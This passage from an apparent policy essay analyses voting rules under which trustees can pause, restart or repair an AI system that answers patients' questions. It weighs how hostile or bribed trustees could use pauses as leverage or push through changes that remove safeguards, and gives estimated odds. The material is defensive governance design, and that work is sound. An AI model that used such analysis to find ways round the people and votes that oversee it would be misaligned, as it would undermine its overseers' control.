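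The five trustees still cannot remove a safeguard, appoint allies or delete the evidence of their actions. They need two more votes to change the system, and may try to get them by refusing to switch it back on. Because trustees are not allowed to remove safeguards during a pause, the five would have to restart the system before holding the vote, and the other trustees could then vote no. But the five could threaten to pause the system again the next day, so the rule reduces their leverage but does not eliminate it.

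Requiring seven votes to extend a pause would limit five hostile trustees to pausing the system for a few days at a time, but it would also let three hostile trustees force a restart during an attack. Since a restart could leak patient records again, requiring five votes is probably better for this system.

#### A flaw that only a new change can fix

Suppose engineers discover that every version of the system has the same flaw, which lets outsiders read patient records. The trustees can pause the system, but restoring an earlier version would not help. Only a new repair can fix the flaw, and it needs seven votes.

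Six trustees support the repair. The other three may doubt that it works, may be unreachable, or may have taken bribes. If they doubt that it works, engineers can run the repaired version alongside the current one on test cases, without showing patients its answers. The results might persuade a trustee with honest doubts, but not one who has taken a bribe. Mushkani recommends a similar trial before a city starts using a new control system.

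If the three still refuse, the procedure only lets the other trustees keep the system off or let it run with the leak. If the system answers 2,000 questions a day, a 30-day extension would leave 60,000 questions to doctors and phone lines. Some patients would wait too long for advice, and a few could be seriously harmed or die, even though a working repair was available and most of the board wanted to use it.

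The trustees could reduce this risk by borrowing from Germany's Article 81 and letting five of them make a repair if an independent panel consents. If the earlier odds for each trustee also apply to the panel, the chance that a needed repair fails for lack of votes would drop from 1 in 19 to about 1 in 160. But if an attacker could pass off any change as a repair, their chance of being able to change the system would rise from 1 in 330,000 to about 1 in 11,000.

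That trade-off could be reasonable for a system that answers patients' questions, especially if each emergency repair expires after 30 days. It would be much harder to justify for a system that controls weapons, where a single hostile change could do more harm than a long shutdown.
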